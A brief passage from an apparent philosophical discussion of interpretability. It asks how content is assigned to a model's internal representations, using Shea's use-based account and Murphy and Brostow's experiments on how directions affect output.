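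The paper suggests looking at how a system uses a representation in a task, much as Shea did when assigning content to clusters. Murphy and Brostow's experiments partly do this, because they test how a direction affects the output. But a direction that makes a model output "dog" would do so under either interpretation. To choose between them, we would also need to know whether outputting "dog" in response to a fox counts as a mistake.
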